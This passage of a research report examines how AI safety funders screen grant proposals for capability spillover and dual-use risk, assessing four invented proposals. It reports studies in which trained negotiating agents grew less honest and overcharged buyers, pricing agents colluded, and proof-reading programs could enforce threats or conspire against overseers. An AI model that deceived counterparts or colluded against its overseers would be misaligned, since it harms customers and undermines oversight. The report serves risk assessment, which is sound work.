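The phrase "more dangerous systems" can cover both gains in general capabilities and dual-use skills, so an applicant can discuss one and leave out the other, as with the red-teaming item on the X-risk sheet. The Foundation publishes no weights for the five criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how serious a risk has to be to rule out an otherwise strong proposal.

Two pages also leave little room to discuss possible spillovers, and an applicant who volunteers one may fear early rejection. The second stage is better suited to this discussion because a reviewer can ask what else the training might improve, and the applicant can respond by adding a capability test to the plan.

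Proposals with significant commercial potential are less likely to score well on neglectedness because, the Foundation explains, research aimed at commercially valuable results or patents can usually find other funding. This indirectly screens out some capabilities spillover, since companies pay for work that makes their systems more capable. But if nobody else would have done a project soon, funding it also brings about its side effects much earlier. The risk criterion therefore matters most for proposals that score well on neglectedness.

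### Rules for dual-use skills and benchmarks

The Cooperative AI Foundation also wrote guidelines for particular kinds of project. One of its two top priorities for 2025 was research on what AI systems can do that affects cooperation. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities (High Priority)* states that the Foundation is particularly likely to fund definitions and metrics that separate desirable from undesirable uses of a capability. To give our own example, not the Foundation's, a single score for persuasiveness would not do this, but a team could report how often an agent persuades others to accept deals that benefit both sides and how often it persuades them to accept deals that harm them.

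The firmest rule concerns opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its actions partly to steer what its co-players learn, and peer incentivisation, in which agents reward or punish one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents* describes both as potentially dual-use and rules out funding any project whose contribution to downside risks outweighs its benefits.

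The same guidelines favour techniques that probably lead to high social welfare if everyone adopts them, that give nobody a reason to switch, and that still work if some agents don't adopt them. The first condition would count against many methods of extortion, because a population whose agents all carry out threats against one another does badly. The last condition is weaker protection against extortion than it may appear, because it seems to concern whether a technique works among agents that don't use it, and a technique for successfully extorting those agents could satisfy it.

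The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Guidelines for Benchmarks and Evaluations* also require applicants who propose benchmarks to justify why they expect that AI progress will not quickly saturate their metrics by bringing models to the top of the scale. This requirement resembles an informal version of the correlation test, since a benchmark that mostly measures general capability is likely to saturate as models improve.

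The resemblance doesn't extend to the Foundation's suggested remedy, a sliding scale of difficulty. A team could keep adding harder levels to a test of how well models predict one another's moves. The test might never saturate, yet it could still rank models in the same order as their general capability. The demand protects a funder from paying for a benchmark that is soon useless, but it doesn't show that the benchmark measures anything distinct from general capability. To check that, a reviewer would also have to ask for the capabilities correlation.

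The other requirements for benchmarks address problems that have already come up in cooperation tests. Applicants must state whether agents play against copies of themselves or other co-players, and describe those co-players. They must also consider how easily others could exploit an agent that scores well.

The Cooperative AI Foundation also says in its *Technical and Methodological Guidelines* that it does not expect to fund work on fully cooperative settings or work in which agents share rewards, because it believes the most important failures of cooperation occur between agents with different objectives. This restriction probably reduces spillover too, though it was not designed to, because it excludes most research on teams of agents with a shared goal, including some of the projects with the most worrying effect on general progress.

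### The joint call of June 2026

The second call is much larger, offering up to $10 million. The Foundation's partners are Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Grants last one or two years and come in two tiers, up to $300,000 and from $300,000 to $1 million.

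The subject is also narrower, because the funders want research on large populations of agents that belong to many people and organisations. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) argues for this focus on the grounds that making individual models safe is not enough once they interact, and that market forces will solve only some of the resulting problems.

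The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners list eight considerations for reviewers. Seven cover fit with the research agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, "philanthropic fit", feasibility, the team's expertise and cost. The eighth lets individual funders add their own conditions. A project has philanthropic fit if a market, coordination or incentive failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem, so this consideration has the same role that neglectedness had in 2025. The list does not include whether the research might do harm.

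*Out-of-Scope Topics*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of ten excluded topics, includes "Capability advancement". The funders exclude work that aims primarily to increase agents' individual or collective capabilities, including their "general cooperative capabilities", without a clear safety motivation. They also reject projects that mainly improve performance at some task and in which the safety analysis is minor or added afterwards, "regardless of framing."

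The first part of this rule is about motive and the second is about content. A researcher may sincerely want safer agents but propose a project that mostly produces a stronger negotiator. That project could pass the first part, but it fails the second.

Because the 2026 rule names cooperative capabilities, applicants cannot win a grant just by arguing that any improvement in cooperation is an improvement in safety, even if they cite the hypothesis by Dafoe and colleagues that broad gains in cooperative competence tend to raise welfare.

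### What a test of primary contribution catches

The funders give no worked examples, so these applications of their rule are this report's own. Liu, Chen and colleagues' haggling buyer would fail because the main contribution is an agent that gets better prices. *SPIRAL*, which aimed to improve reasoning, would also fail. Yuan and colleagues' cooperative training would probably fail too, even with an added section on safe teamwork, because the experiments measure performance on games and reasoning benchmarks. The rule is well suited to catching the safetywashing in grant applications that Ren and colleagues warned about.

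Judging a proposal by its primary contribution is a poor way to screen for capabilities externalities, which are by definition side effects. A project that mainly contributes to safety can still have a large one. For example, Piche and colleagues' work on cooperative agents also produced a reusable training technique, which a reviewer who looks only at the primary contribution has no reason to ask about.

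The same gap affects the research that the funders most want. In the full agenda, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners stress the importance of realistic test environments in which populations of advanced agents use tools, remember past events and deal with economic constraints over long periods. Such an environment could help researchers detect collusion, but a company could also use it to train more capable agents, especially if the team publishes the code. The funders require the environments to be safe and secure, but their stated reason is to let researchers study dangerous collective behaviour without it escaping into uncontrolled deployment.

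The agenda also includes work on smaller models trained to behave like the most advanced ones, because simulations with thousands of advanced agents would be expensive. A cheaper model that faithfully reproduced an expensive one's behavior would be valuable to anyone who sells agents, and efficiency is one of the general goals on the X-risk sheet. Either kind of project would pass the test of primary contribution if its purpose was to study safety.

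The test can also reject too much. Under a literal reading, it would count software that detects collusion more accurately as "a system that performs better at a task". Reviewers will presumably treat that task as safety work, but an agent trained to keep its promises is a harder case. One reviewer could see better performance in commercial contracts, while another could see an agent that people can trust. Because the test applies "regardless of framing", applicants cannot settle the matter by describing the project favourably, but reviewers still have to choose a description themselves.

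### A risk criterion compared with a scope rule

In 2026, a rule about scope does some of the work that a criterion about risk did in 2025.

| | 2025 call | 2026 joint call |
|---|---|---|
| Where capability gains matter | Under risk, one of five criteria | In an exclusion from scope |
| What reviewers judge | Possible harm, and how the team manages it | The main contribution, and whether safety is secondary |
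| Commercially valuable work | Less likely to score well | Needs a market or incentive failure; commercial product development is excluded |
| Dual-use skills | Explicit warnings in the guidelines | No general rule |
| Test of general capability before and after | Not required | Not required |

Two hypothetical proposals show how the rules differ. The first studies how collusion spreads among agents, which requires developing a much cheaper way to train agents for long tasks. Under the 2025 criterion, reviewers could object to the training method or ask the team to keep it private. Under the 2026 rule, the proposal is in scope because its main contribution is to safety. The second proposal trains agents to find fairer compromises in contracts and ends with a short safety analysis. It might pass under the 2025 criterion if reviewers expected little harm, but it is out of scope under the 2026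 rule, no matter how small its spillover.

Applicants can check their ideas against a scope rule before they start writing, which matters to a funder that received mostly out-of-scope proposals in 2024, and reviewers can apply the rule without forecasting the future of AI. But a scope rule doesn't distinguish large spillovers from small ones. A risk criterion can in principle, although a reviewer without measurements has to guess their size.

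The 2026 call gives some guidance on dual-use skills. In its research agenda, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners invite work on credible commitments, especially mutually conditional commitments and other approaches that can reduce downside risks. They also ask for defences against threats and malicious delegates (agents that misuse authority someone has given them). The agenda favours the kind of commitment that Dafoe and colleagues thought most likely to help cooperation more than coercion. It guides what people propose, but it gives reviewers no explicit ground for rejecting an otherwise excellent project on one-sided commitments.

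The Cooperative AI Foundation still applies its risk criterion in its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* (2026), which requires applicants to consider whether their research might contribute to more dangerous systems and whether they can mitigate such risks. The partners may have left this criterion out of the joint call as a compromise, though they have not explained why. The Foundation could still use the eighth consideration to attach a risk condition to any project it funds itself.

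Funders could require a measurement without setting up a new system. Schmidt Sciences, which runs the joint call, usually pays for large projects in one-year instalments that depend on reported progress. A team that trains models could report general benchmark scores from before and after training in its first annual report, and the funder could discuss any large gain before paying for the second year. None of the partners has announced such a requirement, and it would miss spillover through published methods and test environments.

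### Low-spillover work outside the 2026 call

Three of the other exclusions cover research that seems unlikely to add much to general capabilities:

- purely conceptual, philosophical or policy work with no technical element or plausible path to implementation;
- simple games, such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, without a credible method for extending the results to realistic agents;
- training methods, model specifications or constitutions that make individual agents more cooperative, if the evaluation stops at individuals or pairs.

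Written analyses support a low estimate of capabilities spillover for some of this work. Hendrycks and his co-author thought spillover should be easier to avoid in research on cooperative dispositions. Hendrycks and Mazeika ticked none of the capability boxes on the X-risk sheet for their theoretical example, a paper on power-seeking.

Research on simple games keeps capabilities spillover low only if nobody trains a capable model on the games. Calculating the best strategies on paper makes no model more capable, but *SPIRAL* improved language models' general reasoning by training them on games just as simple.

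In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation was more welcoming to all three. Its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities (High Priority)* made dispositions a high priority, including theoretical arguments about which ones are desirable. It asked applicants to consider exploitability, however, because few people would deploy an agent that cooperates with everyone and loses to cheats. The Foundation also accepted simplified models if applicants explained how well the results should generalise, and it did not require applicants to use language models.

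The funders say they excluded topics from the 2026 call because those topics are being pursued through other channels, concern individual agents instead of interactions between agents belonging to many owners, or fall outside the call's technical, system-level focus. None of these reasons concerns spillover. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners say that earlier studies using games made important progress, but that such settings have important limitations.

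Good evidence supports asking researchers to test whole groups. In Hsing and colleagues' trade-war game, the effect of one cooperative member depended on team size, which tests on individuals or pairs could not have revealed. Tilli's criticisms of familiar games also support the demand for realistic settings.

The exclusions are also less absolute than their headings suggest. The agenda covers how training data and model specifications affect an agent's tendency to cooperate, so a team that trains cooperative dispositions can qualify by testing them in a larger population. It also includes formal definitions of collective agency (when a group of agents behaves like a single agent with goals of its own), provided that researchers can apply them to realistic systems. Testing existing commercial models in groups, without training them, need not have much spillover.

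Still, the rules push applicants towards advanced models, large simulations and reusable software, and away from some of the research with the least potential to speed up AI. This is reasonable for one call with a specific purpose, but it would be a worse policy for the whole field, because the excluded work is often cheap and can show which properties are worth testing at scale. The Foundation's fellowship remains open to any cooperation problem that involves AI, but for 2027 it offers no living stipend, only $7,000 a year for computing and conferences.

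### What the Foundation has paid for

Applications for the joint call closed in August 2026, and the funders promised decisions in the autumn. They do not appear to have announced any awards by early December, so nobody can yet compare the new rules with the projects chosen under them.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's earlier grants give some idea of how much difference the exclusions make. In July 2025 it listed five recent awards, some of which began in 2024. The last column below is this report's own assessment, based on short public summaries.

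| Project | Grant | Likely treatment under the 2026 exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that adapt quickly to new teams (New York University) | $150,974 | Doubtful: the tests use a board game, and faster adaptation may count as a cooperative capability |
| How training data lead to goals such as spite (Center on Long-Term Risk) | £74,344 | Out, unless it tests groups of agents |
| Measuring coercive capabilities (Uppsala University) | 639,830 kronor | Possible, if it connects these capabilities to effects on whole systems |
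| AI support for humanitarian negotiators (Harvard University) | $213,707 | Out, because it helps humans cooperate |
| Risks to international security from interacting agents (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute) | 373,000 kronor | Out, if it remains a policy study |

No project on this list clearly qualifies in its current form, although several could be adapted. A risk criterion would matter most for the New York project. It aims to help agents learn other agents' norms and preferences from a few interactions, which is useful both for cooperation and for exploiting strangers. The plan includes a test of whether the agents can withstand exploitative strategies. The summary mentions no test of whether they exploit others, and none of the five summaries mentions measuring general capabilities. Reviewers may have asked for either one privately.

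Some older awards also involve skills that the Foundation later flagged. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists a 2023 grant of £10,000 for extending opponent shaping to more complex games. In its 2025 guidelines, the Foundation described opponent shaping as potentially dual-use. Its grant list also includes $140,000 for research on agents that commit to a strategy to promote cooperation among others. Neither grant was necessarily a mistake, because people need to understand a technique to defend against it. But the Foundation does not explain in its grant summaries how it weighed the benefits against the risks.

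There is also little evidence on whether screening for risk leads to better results. The Cooperative AI Foundation says in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025) that many of the projects it has funded are unfinished and that it is still early to draw conclusions about their long-term impact.

### Other funders

Outside the joint call, Schmidt Sciences also supports research on agents' ability to coordinate. Its *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes a pilot programme meant to advance foundational research on communication and coordination between agents. One of the programme's projects is GlossoGen, a platform for studying how communication develops in populations of agents. The platform could help people detect covert messages, and the joint call lists new forms of communication among its interests. GlossoGen might also help developers build teams of agents that communicate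 more efficiently. A funder that excludes a subject from one call may therefore still support it elsewhere.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on multi-agent security, has different priorities from the joint call, though both favour practical systems over purely theoretical approaches. Its *Request for Proposals* asks for robust safeguards against collusion, deception and manipulation. It also favours designs that protect vulnerable participants and prevent unhealthy concentrations of influence, while the joint call excludes research on inequality between people with stronger and weaker agents. None of the five priorities listed in the Foresight request concerns general capabilities.

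The Foresight Institute asks applicants to show clearly how their work will make multi-agent environments safer. It also welcomes agents that can identify, negotiate and enforce arrangements that benefit both sides, so a team could meet the safety request by building a better negotiator. The joint call would reject the same project if the negotiator was its main contribution. Neither funder's published rules would require the team to check whether the negotiator had also improved at other tasks.

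## Four proposals assessed from start to finish

A reviewer who wants more than a scope rule can apply all the tools to one proposal at a time. The four research proposals below are invented, but each is modelled on a real study or contest. The assessments are this report's own, not those of any funder or author.

### Training negotiators by self-play

A university group wants to train a language model to negotiate by playing against copies of itself. The group hopes the resulting agents will let fewer good deals fail and find trades that suit both sides.

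The model for this proposal is *Breaking the Impasse*, which trained small Qwen3 models on three language games. In one, two players trade five kinds of resource that each values differently. Such trades can benefit both players, but the game gives +1 to whoever ends with the higher value and −1 to the other. A trade that benefits both equally earns neither player any reward. This scoring turns a mixed-motive game into one of pure conflict, so it leaves out the benefit that the group promises.

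On the X-risk questionnaire, the group should tick three of the four capability boxes. Self-play is ordinary capabilities research (item 11), the training gives agents practice in planning and sequential decision making (item 12), and any safety gain comes from agents becoming better bargainers (item 14).

A before-and-after comparison on general benchmarks would test for spillover, and in this case results already exist. The average on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge rose from 31.1 to 38.7 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 34.4 to 41.2 for the 8-billion one. The best of four earlier training methods had already reached 35.6 and 40.5, so the new method added 3.1 and 0.7 points to what was already achievable. Both models were base models, which tend to exaggerate such gains, so the group should start from a model that already follows instructions. It should also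 train a second copy on a game without bargaining, for comparison.

The check for harmful uses is more worrying. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy and sell groceries for profit. Another language model, with access to both sides' true price limits, rated the agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against the agent's own interest). Training lowered the buyer's score by 0.35 points and the seller's by up to 0.72, though deception was not part of the reward. In one version, the trained seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money by dealing with it.

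Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained one model on profit by having it play both roles against itself, as this proposal describes. The trained pair closed fewer deals, and the two sides' combined gains fell by up to 14% of the available surplus.

Results from the haggling buyer that Liu and colleagues trained suggest that desperate sellers might suffer most. When the seller pleaded desperately for a higher price, the buyer still took 70% of the bargaining room in completed deals, compared with 42% for GPT-5.4.

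Without this project, very similar work would appear soon. Liao, Tomlin and Klein had already used self-play to train language models to negotiate in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024). At least five more studies of trained negotiators appeared between April and October 2026, about one every six weeks, including *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) and the sellers that Tabacof and Joglekar trained. If the project came six weeks before similar work, even a 0.1% speed-up of the whole field would bring general progress forward by only an hour, but any benefit would also come only six weeks early. The project would add little, mostly skill at taking money from the other side.

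### Fine-tuning for cooperative dispositions

Another group wants to fine-tune a model so that it tends to cooperate when its interests partly conflict with a partner's. The proposal follows *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which generated training examples from a utility function. One of the function's parameters, κ, was 0 for a "rational" agent and 0.5 for a "moral" one.

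In a trust game, where one player invests in another who can return some of the proceeds, the moral agent invested at a rate of 0.99 and reciprocated at 0.88. In an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can refuse it, the moral and rational agents both always proposed an equal split. A team that tested its agents only on proposals in the ultimatum game would have concluded that the moral training had no effect.

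If training only changes which option the model prefers, the group can leave items 11, 12 and 14 empty. It needs to tick item 13 only if it trains reciprocity in repeated games, which correlates with intelligence in people. Item 8, in the first half of the questionnaire, also matters because it is about whether the approach trades off against economic utility. An agent that gives away its owner's money is less economically useful, and companies may refuse to use it.

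To test for spillover, the group should compare general benchmark scores before and after training, and do the same for a control model fine-tuned on neutral text of the same length and format. Similar training by Hsing and colleagues left school mathematics and programming scores almost unchanged, though their programming test was too small to rule out a gain of several points.

Coercion is a small concern here, because the training teaches no new way to threaten anyone. The larger danger is to the agent's owner, because an agent that almost always invests will keep losing to a partner that never gives anything back. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier findings that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but also make models easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

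Collusion needs a separate test, and existing research provides one. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language models that took future profits into account set prices 57% above the level sellers would settle on in a single round of competition. When the prompt told them to avoid collusion, without explaining how, their prices fell to 29% below that level. The group could run this game with its model before and after training. If moral training raises prices, the agents have learned to cooperate with each other at the customers' expense.

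The group should repeat the test after tuning the agents' instructions for profit, because a commercial user would do that. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that such tuning made tacit collusion more stable and that the effect carried over to markets with different demand.

It is harder to estimate what would happen without the project. Companies want pleasant agents, but they have little reason to pay for agents that benefit strangers. Waiting for better models may not help either, since *Corrupted by Reasoning* concludes that greater capability does not naturally bring cooperation. A delay of about a year seems plausible, but that is a guess.

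### Building a mixed-motive benchmark

A third group wants to build a benchmark of situations in which agents' interests partly conflict. The group would model it on the contest that Smith and colleagues describe, in which teams developed agents for five settings: choosing a pub, haggling, forming a state, organising workers and competing in a reality show. The benchmark would improve safety indirectly, by showing developers and regulators which models treat others badly before millions of people depend on them.

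A reviewer would first ask what the new benchmark could reveal that existing ones don't. Affonso found a difference that an average cooperation rate would hide. In games with a known last round, Anthropic's frontier models cooperated 57% of the time in that round, although nobody could punish them afterwards. Google's newest models cooperated until punishment became impossible, then always defected. A benchmark could report separate scores for cooperation when punishment is possible and when it isn't.

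*M3-BENCH* (2026) analyses agents' reasoning and messages as well as their actions, because agents can cooperate often out of opportunism. This reveals more than actions alone, but if developers later train on the scores, models may learn to write kinder reasoning without acting any differently.

Item 12 of the questionnaire is the difficult one because it covers work that "facilitates research towards" planning and similar abilities, which, read literally, includes almost any demanding benchmark. Hendrycks and Mazeika left it blank for their text adventures because they thought the project contributed little to efficiency.

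The group trains no model, so before-and-after tests don't apply. It should instead run the benchmark on at least 25 to 30 models from different developers and report the capabilities correlation. But the correlation won't show whether publishing the benchmark makes models more capable.

Publication could do so if other people train on what is published, as has happened in bargaining research. In 2024 a benchmark of language models' bargaining skill introduced a dataset of Amazon products and prices. Two years later, Liu and colleagues used 802 of those products to train their haggling buyer. Sotopia, a test of social intelligence, was also later used for training. *Coopshift* (2026) cites the original evaluation, a 2024 paper that uses it to teach social skills, and a 2025 paper on designing rewards for those skills.

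The benchmark's effect on coercion therefore depends on what its score rewards. A developer who trains on the benchmark will get a harder bargainer if an agent scores well by maximising its own payoff, but may get a more considerate one if the score also counts the partner's payoff and the losses of outsiders. The group should choose a score that it would be content for someone to use as a training reward.

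Without this project, another general benchmark would probably appear within months, since the contest paper, *M3-BENCH* and Tewolde and colleagues' CoopEval came out within about five months of one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks applicants to justify building a new benchmark instead of improving an old one, and in 2025 it warned that it was unlikely to fund proposals that overlapped heavily with a community suite it was planning. The case for this proposal depends on its unusual parts, such as the punishment test, which the group could add to an existing suite.

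### Proving results about conditional commitments

The last group wants to prove theorems about programs that read each other's code before they act. The closest real paper, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), studies a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". In a prisoner's dilemma, DupocBot searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects.

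Two copies of DupocBot seem to be stuck, since each waits for a proof about the other. But an earlier result, based on a theorem in logic by Martin Löb, establishes that both find the proof and cooperate if the length limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues settled what happens when DupocBot meets its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. The argument is short:

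1. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns either program into the other, so the two must act in opposite ways.
2. DupocBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate, and the proof system proves only true statements. DupocBot therefore never cooperates with a defector.
3. The only outcome left is that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

An agent that trusts others without proof therefore loses to one that demands proof. Such theorems contribute to safety by showing when agents can trust each other without being exploited.

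Items 11 to 14 would stay empty, but the red-teaming item should have a better answer than the "N/A" that Hendrycks and Mazeika gave for their own theoretical example. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with the proof assistant Lean, and they note in a footnote that such checking could supply rewards for training AI systems to prove theorems. This route to spillover is real but narrow, because Lean already has a very large public library of mathematics. Since there is no trained model to measure, a reviewer could only look later for signs that people who build theorem provers had used the work.

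A program can also use proofs to make threats. Suppose it harms its target unless it can prove that the target will pay. It finds the proof and collects the money if the target always pays. If the target never pays, the program harms it, because the proof system proves no false statements and so no proof of payment exists. The same property that protects DupocBot from exploitation therefore also prevents the target from avoiding harm by bluffing. Duclaux and colleagues do not discuss threats, but they point out that their programs make no reference to payoffs. The logic is the same whether the action is keeping a promise or hurting someone.

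The paper itself is about collusion. It extends the theory to programs that know only part of what their opponent will do, and treats mutual cooperation as a stand-in for two AI systems conspiring against their overseers. In its simulations, cooperation rose as the programs learned more about each other. The paper also proves that if each program could be swapped for one that behaves differently but looks the same to its opponent, the agents do no better than in the ordinary game, where both defect. A designer could therefore restrict what the agents can learn about each other to keep oversight honest, or let them learn more to help them keep promises.

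These dangers are some way off. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the early constructions as brittle because they relied on code matching exactly. It also points to a defence called safe Pareto improvements, which are commitments guaranteed to harm no party.

It is unclear how soon someone else would have answered the DupocBot question. It was on a 2022 list of open problems and stayed open for about four years, which suggests that others would have taken much longer to answer it. But another author published a related Lean formalisation in 2026, and automated provers may soon make such results quick to find.

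### Results side by side

In the table, E marks an entry that rests mainly on evidence from comparable work, and J marks one that rests mainly on judgement.

| | Negotiation by self-play | Cooperative dispositions | Mixed-motive benchmark | Proofs about commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | Small, since the reward ignores the partner (E) | Moderate, if it survives greedy partners (J) | Large, if scores predict behaviour in real use (J) | Moderate, by showing when trust is possible (J) |
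| Boxes ticked, items 11–14 | 11, 12 and 14 (J) | None, or 13 for reciprocity (E) | 12, read literally (J) | None (J) |
| Capability spillover | Clear in small base models, but little beyond earlier methods (E) | Probably small (E) | None until others train on it, as has happened before (E) | Close to none (J) |
| Coercion and deception | Honesty fell in similar training (E) | Low; the agent is more likely to be the victim (E) | Depends on what the score rewards (J) | Supports threats as well as promises (J) |
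| Collusion | Unknown (J) | Possible, especially with reciprocity (J) | Low, if outsiders count in the score (J) | Rises with transparency in simulations (E) |
| Without the project | Similar work within weeks (E) | Perhaps a year later (J) | A similar benchmark within months (E) | Anywhere from months to years (J) |
| Decision | Redesign before funding (J) | Fund, with tests for exploitation and price-fixing (J) | Fund the new parts, with some scenarios kept private (J) | Fund, with work on defences (J) |

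The evidence is weakest for the safety gains, where three of the four entries are judgements. Reviewers can use benchmark scores to assess spillover, but nobody has yet observed how much a cooperation benchmark or a theorem reduces harm from deployed agents.

### When the tools disagree

A reviewer who relied on items 11 to 14 would readily approve the project on the proofs, while one who checked for coercion would hesitate. Neither would be mistaken, because those items cover general capabilities, and a credible threat doesn't require any increase in them. The sensible response is to keep both results and ask the group for something in return, such as a theorem about which targets can safely refuse to pay.

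The benchmark has the reverse problem. A before-and-after test would find no spillover because the group trains nothing, but the history of the Amazon dataset shows that others may train on the benchmark. The correlation test can also mislead. A low correlation with general capability makes the benchmark more useful as a measure, but it may also attract developers who want to improve what ordinary training does not. Whether that is bad depends on how well the score measures consideration for outsiders. If the measure is good, training on it might be the most valuable use of the benchmark, at least until models learn to recognise the test.

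The negotiation project has a large spillover, but its counterfactual effect is small because most of the seven-point gain was already available from methods other people had published. The project's counterfactual benefit is small for the same reason, and the fall in honesty is a reason against the project however fast the field moves. A reviewer who considered only the spillover's small counterfactual effect might approve the project as harmless.

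### Weighing spillover lightly or heavily

Reviewers who agree on all these facts can still rank the proposals differently. To show how, the next table rates each one from 0 to 10 on its safety benefit, its harmful uses and its capability spillover. All three ratings are judgements about the difference the project itself would make. The score is

benefit − harmful uses − w × spillover

where w is the weight a reviewer gives to spillover.

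| Proposal | Benefit | Harmful uses | Spillover | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-motive benchmark | 7 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | −3 |
| Cooperative dispositions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Proofs about commitments | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Negotiation by self-play | 3 | 4 | 4 | −3 | −13 |

A reviewer who worries little about spillover would fund the benchmark first, the dispositions project second and the proofs third. As w rises, the dispositions project overtakes the benchmark at 1, and the proofs overtake the benchmark at about 1.3. The order is fully reversed once w passes 2, where the proofs also overtake the dispositions project.

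Other choices matter as much. At w = 3, counting harmful uses double would tie the proofs with the dispositions project. With the lighter weight, lowering the benchmark's benefit rating by one point would tie it with the dispositions project, and nobody can rate benefits that precisely. Only the negotiation project's place is stable. It comes last under both weights, and would still come last if any one of its ratings changed by a point.

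### Redesigning the negotiation project

The group could first study existing models without training any. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did this with five models before they trained their own. Theory predicts that when only one side knows the other's limit, that side should get the better price, but in all five models the uninformed side did better. The informed agents also scored only about 1.0 to 1.3 out of 4 for honesty, so the problem exists without special training.

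The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $450,000 to a similar project on cooperation and negotiation in language models. Its planned benchmark covered deception and moral reasoning as well as negotiation skill.

Some questions do require training. Showing that the pursuit of profit erodes honesty required training an agent to pursue profit. But a small model was enough, and the group can choose its reward more carefully. Liao and colleagues used a negotiation game whose objective can range from fully cooperative to strictly competitive. Training three copies of a model, one at each end of that range and one in the middle, would show whether dishonesty comes from practice at bargaining or from a selfish reward. The result would help anyone who trains agents, even if none of the copies negotiated better than existing models.

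The plan should include the tests from the start, because a team that has just built an impressive agent has little desire to look for its faults. For this project, the tests would be a pool of several thousand general problems, an honesty rating, the partner's payoff, and the pricing game described above.

It should also include a stopping rule. For example, the group could agree to pause if the trained model gains more than 2 points over the control on general benchmarks, or if its honesty falls by more than 0.2 points. Both single-role results that Miceli-Barone and colleagues report would have crossed the honesty limit. The group would then have to explain to someone outside the team why it should continue, even though it might have an excellent reason, such as that it is studying dishonesty.

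The timing of the checks matters. The haggling buyer, for example, became persuasive only in the second half of 60 rounds of training. A single check after round 20 would have found an incompetent agent and missed what came later. But repeated checks also produce false alarms. If each of four independent checks has a 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%.

Allowing only 1.25% per check brings the total back to about 5%.

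Finally, the group can release its work in stages. It could publish the paper and the tests first, then the training code, and share the trained weights only with researchers who want to check the results. Miceli-Barone and colleagues released their code, their scenarios and six sets of trained weights. They argue that publishing their training methods adds no risk because the methods are well known. This argument is convincing for the methods but less so for the weights, because a model already trained to sell dishonestly saves a malicious user some work, though very little if it has only 8 billion parameters.

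With this redesign, the project might rate 5 for benefit, 2 for harmful uses and 1 for spillover. It would then score 2.5 at the lighter weight and 0 at the heavier one, and would move from last place to third of four in both cases.

The same measures do not work equally well for the other proposals. The benchmark group can keep half its scenarios private, though a company will still receive the questions when its commercial model is tested. The dispositions group can set a stopping rule for losses to greedy partners. A theorem has no weights to withhold, and keeping a proof secret prevents anyone from checking it. The useful changes for the proofs are to study commitments that all parties sign, and defences against commitments that only one party makes.

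### Would another reviewer reach the same decision?

These assessments all depend on reviewers' judgement, and there is little evidence, most of it indirect, of how reliable that judgement is. In the best-known disagreement, over ChatGPT, Christiano and Habryka both knew the field well but gave estimates that did not overlap.

The self-play results show why spillover is hard to forecast. *Breaking the Impasse* compared five training methods on the same games. In the smaller model, their effects on general benchmark scores ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 7.6. The method that lowered the smaller model's scores raised the larger model's by 6 points, the second-best result of the five. A reviewer who knew the games, the model family and the method could still have been wrong about whether scores would rise or fall.

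Reviewers may be better at ranking proposals than scoring them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had two language models from different companies judge the same negotiations. The models ranked 16 experiments for honesty in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.98), but they drew the line between misleading statements and lies in different places. This is weak evidence, because judging finished conversations is much easier than predicting the effects of research, but it is a reason to ask each reviewer which of two proposals has the larger spillover before asking how large the spillovers are.

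Funders could collect better evidence with little effort by scoring reviewers' forecasts. Before a project starts, each reviewer would privately write down the probability of a specific result, such as a gain of more than 2 points on general benchmarks. Once the outcome is known, the funder would count it as 1 if the result occurred and 0 if it didn't, then square the difference between that number and the forecast. Lower scores are better. If the gain occurs, a reviewer who said 80% scores 0.04 and one who said 30% scores 0.49. One project proves little, but after a few dozen, the average scores would begin to separate good forecasters from bad ones. A reviewer who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so one who averages above 0.25 over many projects is less useful to the funder than a fixed forecast of 50%.
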